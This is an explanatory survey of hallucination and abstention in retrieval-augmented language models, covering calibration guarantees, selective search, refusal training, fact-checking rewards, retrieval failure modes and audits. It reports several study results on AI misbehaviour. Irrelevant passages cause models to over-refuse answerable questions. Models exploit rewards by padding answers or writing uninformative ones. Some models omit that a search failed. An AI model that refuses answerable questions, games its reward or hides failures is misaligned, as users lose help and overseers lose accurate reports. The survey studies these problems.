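The same table shows why a guarantee can fail when the questions change. If a developer sets the threshold on easy questions and users then ask hard ones, selective risk rises from 1.4% to 33%, even though the model and threshold stay the same.

A change in the sources can also raise selective risk. If several websites copy a mistaken article, more wrong answers will appear to be supported. If 30% of wrong answers then passed the threshold instead of 10%, selective risk on the hard questions would rise from 33% to 60%. No calculation on the old graded answers can rule this out, because they contain no information about passages that appeared later.

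UniCR claims in its abstract that the method remains valid under such shifts, but its limitations section acknowledges that these shifts may break the exchangeability assumption. Oehri and colleagues suggest setting separate thresholds for answers with high and low claim support rates. This would help if the mix of the two groups changed, but not if supported answers became less accurate. Splitting the answers also leaves fewer graded answers for setting each threshold.

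### Limiting errors among released answers

Newer methods aim directly at selective risk. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *COIN*, start with the fact that an error rate measured on a few answers may be low by luck. They replace it with an upper limit that the true rate should exceed only 5% of the time. If *w* of the *m* graded answers above a threshold are wrong, the exact limit, which statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the value of *R* that satisfies:

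$$P\left(\text{at most } w \text{ errors in } m \text{ answers} \mid \text{error rate } R\right) = 0.05$$

A simpler formula, the Hoeffding bound, gives a looser limit:

$$\frac{w}{m} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2m}}$$

The table shows both limits for an observed error rate of 10%:

| Graded answers above the threshold | Wrong | Exact limit | Hoeffding limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 20% | 27% |
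| 500 | 50 | 12.5% | 15.5% |

COIN selects the most lenient threshold whose upper limit is within the developer's target. Strict targets require a lot of data. To certify a 5% error rate with the exact limit, a developer needs at least 59 graded answers above the threshold, even if all are right. The Hoeffding limit requires at least 600.

Wang and colleagues tested COIN without retrieval on five language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and a target error rate of 15%, COIN kept 85% of the right answers to a set of multiple-choice questions, compared with 49% for an earlier method. At a target of 19%, it kept all of them, but this result is less impressive because the same model was wrong on only about 17% of the questions in a later test and could have met the target by answering everything.

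One result suggests that the exact limit leaves little margin for chance variation. For a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model, COIN appeared to keep 92% of right answers with the Hoeffding limit but 79% with the exact limit, which is tighter and should keep at least as many. The exact version scored lower because Wang and colleagues counted a trial as zero if the error rate on the test questions exceeded the target. If both versions used the same trials, the exact version must have exceeded the target in at least 13 of 100. Chance variation in the test questions probably explains some of these failures.

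Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a very similar method, CIC. They tested it on seven open models, again without retrieval, using semantic entropy as the score. They repeated each test with 100 random divisions of the questions into calibration and test sets. The table gives results on TriviaQA with the exact limit:

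| Model | Error rate if it answers everything | Coverage at a 5% target | Selective risk at a 5% target | Trials with no valid threshold | Coverage at a 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 11.5% | 72% | 4.2% | 0 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 8.8% | 62% | 4.0% | 0 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 12.5% | 39% | 3.7% | 4 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 16.3% | 24% | 3.8% | 34 | 52% |
| Vicuna, 7B | 16.9% | 30% | 5.7% | 99 | 57% |

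Coverage depends on both the model's accuracy and how well the score ranks its answers. The larger Qwen model made fewer errors than Llama overall but answered fewer questions at the 5% target, apparently because semantic entropy separated its right and wrong answers less well. Vicuna passed in only one trial and then missed the target. When nearly every trial fails, the few that pass may do so by chance.

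Each additional threshold tested is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck. Dong and Shinnou's proof covers a list of *K* thresholds fixed in advance and divides the permitted 5% chance of failure by *K*, which is the Bonferroni correction. For 50 thresholds, this correction would raise the exact limit for 50 errors in 500 answers from 12.5% to about 15%. However, their algorithm tests every score in the calibration data without the correction, so the proof doesn't cover it.

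A developer can avoid the correction by testing thresholds from strict to lenient and stopping at the first failure. COIN's formula requires this, but taken literally it would never release an answer, because the strictest threshold accepts only one graded answer, and even if that answer is right, the upper limit on the error rate is 95%. The developer has to start at a threshold, chosen in advance, that accepts enough answers. COIN's practical instructions take the most lenient threshold that passes, even if a stricter one fails, which weakens the guarantee.

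*I-CALM* (2026) applies the Bonferroni correction in a test of GPT-5 mini on PopQA that also compares prompts with different incentives to abstain. A more lenient certified threshold didn't necessarily lead to more answers, because the prompt also changed how often the model stated high confidence.

All these guarantees depend on the definition of a right answer. CIC counts a TriviaQA answer as right if its text similarity to the reference answer passes a cut-off of 0.6, while COIN uses 0.7. Sentences that give different years for the same event can be very similar, so the true error rate may be higher than the certified one. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) adds that developers must choose the definition before calibration and keep it unchanged during evaluation.

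Dong and Shinnou leave RAG to future work. The calculation needs only a score and a grade for each answer, so it would work with a score that includes retrieval compatibility. But the retriever, the document collection and the checker would have to stay comparable between calibration and use.

### Searching when confidence is low

Before abstaining, a system can look for more evidence. The value of a search depends on how often it would change the decision. In the earlier example with a prior of 0.70, a search finds agreement for 590 of 1,000 answers, 30 of them wrong. With λ at 0.2, the system would abstain on all 1,000 questions without a search, at a cost of 0.20 each. With a search, it gives the 590 answers and abstains on the other 410, which costs:

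$$\frac{30 + 0.2 \times 410}{1000} = 0.112$$

The search saves 0.088 per question, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than that. For an answer with a starting confidence of 0.95, the same calculation gives less than 0.02, because the system would usually give the answer anyway. This supports searching only when confidence is low, provided the starting confidence tracks whether the answer is correct.

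Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026), in *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, tested this idea with three commercial models: gpt-5.5, gemini-3.5-flash and claude-sonnet-5. Their method, BeyondUncertainty, first asks the model for a provisional answer and a confidence figure. If confidence is below a threshold, the system retrieves up to five passages by keyword and asks again. Otherwise, it returns the provisional answer. The table gives averages for 3,000 questions with each model. F1 measures the overlap in words with the reference answer:

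| Method | F1 | Passages per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0.401 | 0 | 529 |
| Search for randomly chosen questions | 0.459 | 3.93 | 1,037 |
| Always search | 0.467 | 4.97 | 1,202 |
| BeyondUncertainty | 0.483 | 3.95 | 1,540 |
| Best choice in hindsight | 0.523 | 3.97 | 1,055 |

BeyondUncertainty retrieved 20% fewer passages than always searching but used 28% more tokens, because the provisional answer requires an extra call to the model. Its advantage in quality is small and uneven. It differed significantly from always searching in only three of the 18 combinations of model and question set, and one of those three favoured always searching.

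It is also unclear whether choosing when to search caused the improvement. The two significant gains came when the system searched for 99% and 92% of the questions, so its choices hardly differed from always searching. On one question set, gpt-5.5 searched for every question and still scored 0.015 higher than with the always-search method, about the same as the average gain of 0.016. The different prompt, or random variation between runs, must explain that difference.

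The models' stated confidence was far too high. It averaged 0.85 for gpt-5.5, whose answers exactly matched the reference answer only 36% of the time, though exact matching also rejects some valid answers. For gpt-5.5 and Gemini, the best confidence threshold on separate development questions was 1.0, so the system searched whenever stated confidence was below 1.0. Low confidence predicted whether a search would improve the answer with an AUROC of 0.63.

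With this method, Gemini searched for only 19% of TriviaQA questions and scored slightly higher than it did by always or never searching. On Natural Questions, it searched for 45% and scored 0.368, compared with 0.415 for always searching, apparently because it was confident in many wrong answers that the passages would have corrected.

Systems that can read token probabilities don't need the model to state its confidence. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) searches when a first answer's average negative log-likelihood per token is high. With Qwen2.5 models, answers given without a search became less accurate as the system allowed more uncertainty before searching.

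UniCR also searches again when an answer falls just short of the threshold and few of its claims have support, then recalculates the score. The second attempt gives wrong answers another chance to pass. If each attempt lets through 10% of wrong answers and the attempts are independent, two attempts let through 19%. A developer therefore has to calibrate the threshold on the whole procedure, including the repeated search.

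### Training a model to refuse

Developers can train a model to reply "I don't know" instead of applying a threshold to its answers. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this with retrieval in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don’t Know?*, using Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They first sampled each model's answers without passages to find which questions it could answer from memory. They then added ten passages, either all irrelevant or including one that was useful.

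Irrelevant passages made the models refuse questions they could otherwise answer, which Zhou and colleagues call over-refusal. Qwen refused none of these questions without passages but 35.5% of them with ten irrelevant passages. When the models did answer, they became strongly overconfident.

Zhou and colleagues compared several ways of training a model to refuse. R-tuning teaches it to refuse questions it can't answer from memory, using examples without passages. Other versions add passages to the training examples. The table gives results for Qwen, where overall accuracy counts both right answers and justified refusals:

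| Training | Over-refusal, irrelevant passages | Brier score, irrelevant passages | Overall accuracy, irrelevant passages | Overall accuracy, one useful passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 0.325 | 29.0% | 86.3% |
| R-tuning | 67.8% | 0.408 | 45.7% | 83.0% |
| With irrelevant passages | 27.0% | 0.216 | 62.0% | 78.7% |
| With useful passages | 0% | 0.204 | 40.0% | 82.7% |

R-tuning nearly doubled over-refusal, but overall accuracy rose because many of the model's refusals were justified. Training with irrelevant passages gave the best overall accuracy when retrieval failed but the worst when it succeeded, because the model had learned to refuse some questions that a useful passage could answer. Training with useful passages gave a better Brier score than either, although that model never refused. Refusing well and being well calibrated are therefore separate abilities, and a developer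 has to measure both.

A threshold can compensate for some of these weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues compared the model's uncertainty with and without passages to decide whether it should answer from memory, and applied an abstention threshold only if memory seemed insufficient. Compared with a single threshold, this reduced over-refusal from 46% to 18% for the model trained with irrelevant passages, and raised overall accuracy from 67% to 73%. They chose the thresholds on separate development questions, but published the comparison only for the case where every passage is irrelevant.

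### Rewarding answers that nothing contradicts

Retrieved text can also train a model that will later answer without it. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. A checker, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, compares each whole response with text from web pages and looks only for contradictions. The reward for a response *y* to a prompt *x* is:

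$$r(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the checker finds no contradiction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training compares several responses to the same prompt. If two of eight responses earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two successful responses get a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and the others get −0.6. If all eight earn the same reward, none differs from the average, so the model learns nothing about accuracy from that prompt. A separate penalty helps keep the model close to its original behaviour.

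The table shows the results for Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, along with a rival reward called VeriScore, which is the share of a response's claims that the retrieved text supports:

| Measure | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong answers on PopQA | 71.2% | 43.6% | 26.8% |
| Wrong answers on GPQA, a set of hard science questions | 50.0% | 41.1% | 28.3% |
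| Score for general response quality (AlpacaEval) | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |

With the VeriScore reward, the model could raise its score by adding irrelevant facts or obvious statements, which probably explains the drop in quality. The binary reward gives no credit for such padding and doesn't penalise true claims that the retrieved pages don't mention.

Much of the improvement on short questions came from abstaining. After training, the model abstained on 55% of PopQA questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22% to 40%. Correct answers fell slightly as a share of all questions, from about 20% to 18%. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy was about the same as before training, so the model hadn't lost the knowledge. But it was still wrong on 60% of the PopQA questions it chose to answer (its selective risk), which is far too high for a user who takes an answer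 as a sign that the model is reliable.

The reward also favours responses with fewer claims. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing the check, a response with ten claims earns the reward 60% of the time and one with twenty only 36%. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model mostly left out errors. With a weaker penalty for changing its behaviour, however, the model learned to write very short, uninformative responses that contained little to contradict. The checker's false alarms also encourage shorter responses, since a single one removes the reward for a long, accurate answer.

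The abstention threshold explains why that penalty matters so much. "I don't know" always earns a reward of 1 because it contradicts nothing, while an answer earns 1 only if it passes the check. The reward lost by abstaining, λ, is therefore zero, and the threshold is *p* = 1. The reward alone never favours answering over abstaining, so only the penalty keeps the model from abstaining on everything. The usual reward in training on factual questions has the opposite fault of encouraging guessing, which Kalai and colleagues criticise. It gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so λ is 1.

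A reward of 1 − λ for abstaining would set the threshold between these extremes. For example, a reward of 0.8 for "I don't know" would make answering the better choice only when the chance of passing the check was above 80%. Chen and colleagues don't include this version in their comparison of rewards.

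## Why retrieval does not prevent all confident errors

An abstention threshold stops a wrong answer only if some signal shows that the answer is doubtful. Retrieved passages often provide that signal, but some errors do not show up in the support score, the conflict score or the likelihood. Whether an error shows up depends on what the search returned and how the model used it.

### When the search finds nothing useful

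Suppose a user asks who the first stage manager of the Sydney Opera House was, and the collection doesn't contain the name. The retriever still returns the highest-scoring passages, perhaps about the roof tiles. If the model invents a name, the support and conflict scores are both low because no passage mentions or contradicts it. The model may still give the name a high likelihood, since irrelevant text can make a model more certain.

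Low support is a useful warning here, although a true answer from memory would get the same scores.

Search is also likely to fail on many facts a model doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that after pretraining alone, a model's error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least about the fraction of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A fact that appears once in a huge body of text is probably on few web pages, so a search may miss it. If the search finds it, there may be no second source to check it against.

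Telling a model to abstain when it lacks evidence works well in simple cases. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) found in a 50-question test that this instruction alone stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from answering when they should have abstained. But both models also refused 10% of the questions they could have answered, and the older GPT-3.5-turbo still answered some questions with conflicting evidence.

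A model's answer doesn't always mention that a search failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which researchers disabled the search tool, gave models tasks that would normally need it, and counted how often the final message didn't mention the problem. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra.

### Passages that are related but insufficient

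A passage on the right subject can be more misleading than an irrelevant one. Suppose a user asks how much the opera house's organ cost, and the passages describe the organ but give only the cost of the whole building, 102 million Australian dollars. The model might give that figure for the organ. A good checker would report low support and little conflict. A weaker one might report high support because the claim shares most of its words with the passages. Checkers miss about half of such unsupported claims.

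In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) classified the retrieved context before looking at any answer. They call it sufficient if it allows some plausible answer to the question. For the question "What country does Ali live in?", the context "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Sufficient context can still be false, since the definition requires only that the answer be plausible.

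Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply the definition to whole datasets. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. The passages were often insufficient. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several steps, they were insufficient for 55.4% of questions, even though the passages come with the dataset.

When the passages were insufficient, the leading models were still right 35% to 62% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Some of these correct answers came from training, some were guesses, and some used information from training to fill a small gap in the passages. The remaining responses were wrong answers or abstentions, and wrong answers were generally more common, especially on questions that require several steps.

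Adding passages also made models abstain less:

| Model | Abstained without passages | Abstained with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this drop in abstention is desirable, because the passages answer many of the questions. Gemini's 100% abstention rate may also be partly due to the prompt, since a capable model would normally try to answer a few questions from memory. The drop is harmful when a model stops abstaining but the passages don't contain the answer.

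A system that abstains whenever the context is insufficient loses every correct answer the model would have given in those cases. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's stated confidence in a logistic regression. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA, this raised accuracy by more than 5 points over confidence alone when the system answered about 70% of the questions. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on MuSiQue, adding the label did not help, apparently because that model answered only 18.4% of the questions correctly.

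These models date from 2024, and newer ones may abstain more appropriately. The sufficiency label is still useful because it doesn't depend on the answer. A checker can wrongly accept an answer about the organ because the answer repeats the words of a passage, but a model given only the question and the passages can detect that the organ's price is missing.

### Wrong and outdated pages

A page written in 2021 might have correctly stated that the opera house's Concert Hall was closed for renovation. If a search returns this page years after the hall reopened, the model may answer that the hall is closed. The support score is high, and the conflict score is near zero unless another passage disagrees. Likelihood is probably high too because the page is in the prompt, so none of the three signals indicates the error.

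The likelihood a model assigns to an answer without the retrieved passages can help if the model learned the correct fact, as in the tests of FRANQ with altered passages, but not if it learned the same mistake. Kalai and colleagues point out that large training collections contain many factual errors, which models can reproduce. Later training removes some of these errors, including common misconceptions. Search engines index many of the websites in the training data, so a retrieved page may repeat an error that the model learned.

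Such shared errors violate the assumption that likelihood and retrieval are independent evidence. Suppose the retrieved passages agree with 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and that likelihood is high for 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the two signals were independent, both would favor 72% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 24. This would raise the estimated probability that an answer is right from 0.70 to 0.98.

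Now suppose the wrong answers that the passages support are mostly popular misconceptions, and 90% of them have a high likelihood. Both signals then look good for 9% of wrong answers instead of 3%:

$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.90}{0.10 \times 0.90} = 8$$

The correct estimate is now 0.95, the same as from agreement alone, so likelihood adds no information. A system that assumes independence would estimate that about 2% of these answers are wrong, but about 5% are.

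It therefore matters how many of a model's errors are stable beliefs. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) found that many false answers change when the prompt is reworded, which suggests that they are guesses. Misconceptions that survive rewording are harder to detect, and web pages are more likely to contain them too.

Web pages written by language models could make it more common for a model and its retrieved sources to share the same error. If a model invents a date and someone publishes it, a similar model may later give the same date and retrieve the page as support. That agreement would be little better evidence than getting the same answer from one model twice. People can also plant false pages for retrieval systems to find.

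### Correct passages, wrong answers

A model can give a wrong answer even when the retrieved passage is accurate. Suppose a passage states that Jørn Utzon won the design competition in 1957 and resigned in 1966, and the model answers that he resigned in 1957. Support should be low and conflict high, even if likelihood is high. Comparing an answer with its passages works best on this kind of error. The checker will miss it only if it misreads the passage the same way, which is more likely when the same model writes and checks the answer.

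The signals are much less useful when the model reads a passage correctly but applies it to the wrong case. Suppose a tenant in Melbourne asks how much notice a landlord must give. The retriever returns an accurate page about Sydney, which is in a different state with its own tenancy law, and the model answers from that page, "A landlord must give 60 days' notice." The claim follows from the passage, so support is high, conflict is low, and likelihood is probably high as well.

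A checker that compares an answer with the retrieved passage may not be given the question, so it can miss an answer that matches the passage but is wrong for the question. A system can reduce this risk by adding the question's conditions to each claim. For example, a page about Sydney may support the claim "a landlord must give 60 days' notice", but it doesn't support "In Melbourne, a landlord must give 60 days' notice", provided the retrieved passage still shows which city it covers.

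Joren and colleagues found that models often gave wrong answers even when the context was sufficient to answer the question, and usually did so more often than they abstained. Some of the apparent errors arose because the dataset's reference answer disagreed with the source. Others occurred because the model failed to combine facts that were all in the context. In many cases, the cause was hard to determine.

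### Answers that no passage states

Suppose one passage gives 1963 as the planned opening year of a building and another gives 1973 as the actual year. A user asks how many years late the building opened, and the model answers eight. Neither passage alone entails or contradicts this answer, so a system that checks passages one at a time finds low support and little conflict, the same scores it would give the correct answer, ten.

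Giving the checker both passages together helps only if the checker can subtract. MiniCheck-7B and ThinknCheck did little better than guessing on arithmetic, so either might accept the wrong figure. If one does, and the model has high confidence in its calculation, every signal will indicate that the wrong answer is reliable.

Retrieval may not prevent errors on questions whose answers don't depend on documents. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, it answered "2" or "3", but the correct answer is 1. They attribute such errors partly to models processing tokens rather than individual letters. A short computer program would count the letters correctly.

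The table summarises what the signals would typically show for each wrong answer. Likelihood here means the likelihood with the passages in the prompt:

| Failure | Support score | Conflict score | Likelihood | Does every signal look good? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant is found | Low | Low | Low or high | No |
| Passages are related but insufficient | Low, unless shared words mislead the checker | Low | Often high | Sometimes |
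| Passages are wrong or outdated | High | Low, unless another passage disagrees | High | **Yes** |
| A correct passage is misread | Low | High | Often high | Only if the checker misreads it too |
| A correct passage is misapplied | High, unless the claim includes the question's conditions | Low | High | **Yes** |
| The answer needs inference or calculation | Low or unreliable | Low or unreliable | Low or high | Sometimes |

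A stricter threshold on these three signals won't remove the errors marked "Yes" without also removing most correct answers. A system needs other information to catch these errors, such as a page's date, where its claims came from, or whether it covers the user's situation.

### Audits of deployed systems

Audits of commercial products show how many errors remain in practice, but usually not which signals failed. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) reports the first preregistered test of AI tools for legal research, meaning that the researchers fixed their plan in advance. Some providers had advertised that retrieval eliminates or avoids hallucinations, or guaranteed "hallucination-free" legal citations.

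The audit covered Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Each tool hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. They hallucinated less often than GPT-4 used as a general chatbot, but fell far short of their advertising. Misapplied passages are a particular danger in law, because an accurate statement of a rule may come from another jurisdiction or from before a change in the law. The products have probably changed since 2024, so these figures shouldn't be taken as their current error rates.

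The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a larger audit conducted with the BBC and public broadcasters in 18 countries, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on news in 14 languages. Journalists from 22 organisations rated more than 3,000 responses, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

The main results appear in AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, a summary from an association of broadcasters:

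| Problem | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| At least one significant issue of any kind | 45% |
| Serious sourcing problems | 31% |
| Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information | 20% |

The 20% figure is closer to a rate of false answers than the often-quoted 45%, but even the responses it counts may contain many accurate statements. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its responses, more than twice the share for any other assistant, largely because of poor sourcing.

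Sourcing problems matter for confident errors because readers may take a link as proof that the page supports the statement beside it. An EBU and BBC guide to the failures lists inaccurate sourcing claims separately from links to invented sources. It also lists an overconfident tone and the incorrect attribution of syndicated content, which can make one report look like several.

The results were better than in an earlier BBC study, but the EBU and BBC caution that the two studies can't be compared directly. The audit is therefore only weak evidence of how fast the assistants are improving.

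### Error rates with and without search

The clearest way to measure what search contributes is to test one model on the same questions with and without search. Developers sometimes publish related figures that don't make this comparison. OpenAI tested *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), an update to ChatGPT's most-used model, on medicine, finance, law and other high-stakes subjects. VentureBeat reports that the update reduced hallucinations by 26.8% when the model used web search and improved reliability by 19.7% when it relied on its own knowledge.

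Both figures compare the new model with an older one, so they do not show how much search reduces the new model's errors. They show that the model improved both with and without search, and apparently more with search. If both figures are relative reductions in errors, and the older model was wrong 10% of the time with search and 20% without, the new rates would be 7.3% and 16.1%. Other starting rates would fit the published figures equally well.

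Absolute rates are available for some 2025 models that were able to search. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives these results:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

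All four models could search, but the worst had almost three times the error rate of the best. Web access therefore explains only part of how often a model is wrong. The models may differ in how often they search, how well they read what they find, and how much they add from memory.

Easier test questions can hide these errors. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* gives rates between 0.6% and 5.7% for five models, including o3, on three public sets of prompts, again with browsing. The rate for o3 on real ChatGPT traffic was therefore more than twice its rate on any of the public sets, although OpenAI may not have graded the two in exactly the same way.

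OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the reported ones. OpenAI selected these conversations because they are difficult, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary use. It is unclear from the test description whether the models could search.

### Why tests that reward guessing matter even with search

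Kalai and colleagues base their argument about guessing on the usual scoring rule, which gives one point for a right answer and zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". An answer with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, so guessing has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know" whenever there is any chance of being right.

Tests that give no credit for abstaining reward guessing, whether or not the model uses retrieval. Search raises the share of questions that a model can answer, but some facts, such as an unlisted birthday, aren't on any page. If the search fails, the model still has a better chance of scoring if it guesses. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining. Developers use test scores to choose between models and training methods, so they may end up favouring systems that guess.

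Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and subtract points for errors:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

With this penalty, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above *t*. At a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, so an answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and the expected score drops to 0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1.0.

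Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four commercial models on 4,326 factual questions. They compared ordinary answers with a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers in the table follow from the published scores:

| Model | Right, ordinary | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, ordinary | Wrong, with safeguard |
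|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and about two thirds of the wrong answers but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty. The result at zero penalty is less informative, because the researchers changed the safeguard there to choose the better of two answers instead of abstaining.

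Stating the penalty didn't make the models abstain often enough. They abstained more as the threshold rose, but without the safeguard all four had negative scores at penalties of three and nine points, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

One objection is that better scoring can't help because a model has no way to tell when it lacks knowledge. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that a language model produces whatever text fits the pattern, and that "I don't know" is just another pattern. The safeguard's results count against the strong form of this objection. For Gemini 3 Pro, the safeguard removed about 14% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones. If inconsistency had no relation to error, the two rates would have been about the same. A RAG system can also use evidence from outside the model, such as a sufficiency label. The objection is stronger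 for errors that the model repeats every time it answers.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts that scoring makes hallucination worse but argues that some hallucination is unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues reply that it is avoidable because a model can abstain. Both can be right, because some errors are unavoidable only when a model must answer every question. A model could avoid all errors by always abstaining, but it would then be useless.

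It is also uncertain whether changing the tests would change how developers train models. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that a new scoring rule affects training directly only where developers also use the test as training data. Elsewhere, developers would have to train models for honesty separately. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) supports this approach. It found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly for larger models. *I-CALM* puts its incentives in the prompt and needs no training, so it also suits developers who use someone else's model.

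Published results suggest that current models differ greatly in how readily they guess. On a test of factual knowledge by the company Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 was right 57% of the time, the highest accuracy recorded at that point. But as the newsletter writer karozieminski explains, when it didn't give a right answer, it guessed 86% of the time instead of abstaining. About 37% of all its responses were therefore wrong and only 6% were abstentions, which is about 0.65 wrong answers for every right one. The website Live in the Future puts this ratio at 1.5 because it divides 86 by 57, but the 86% is a share of only the questions the model didn't get right, not of all questions.

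Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was far more cautious on a different, multilingual test. According to hugobowne's *Honesty & Hallucinations*, it answered "Unsure" 55.2% of the time and was wrong 12.1% of the time. If all its other responses were right, about 27% of the answers it gave were wrong, so its answers were still unreliable even though it abstained often.

Better incentives also can't correct an error the model is confident in. A penalty for wrong answers leads a model to abstain only when its confidence is below the stated threshold. If a model learned a mistake in training and the retrieved pages repeat it, the model may be 99% confident and will give the wrong answer even when the threshold is 90%.
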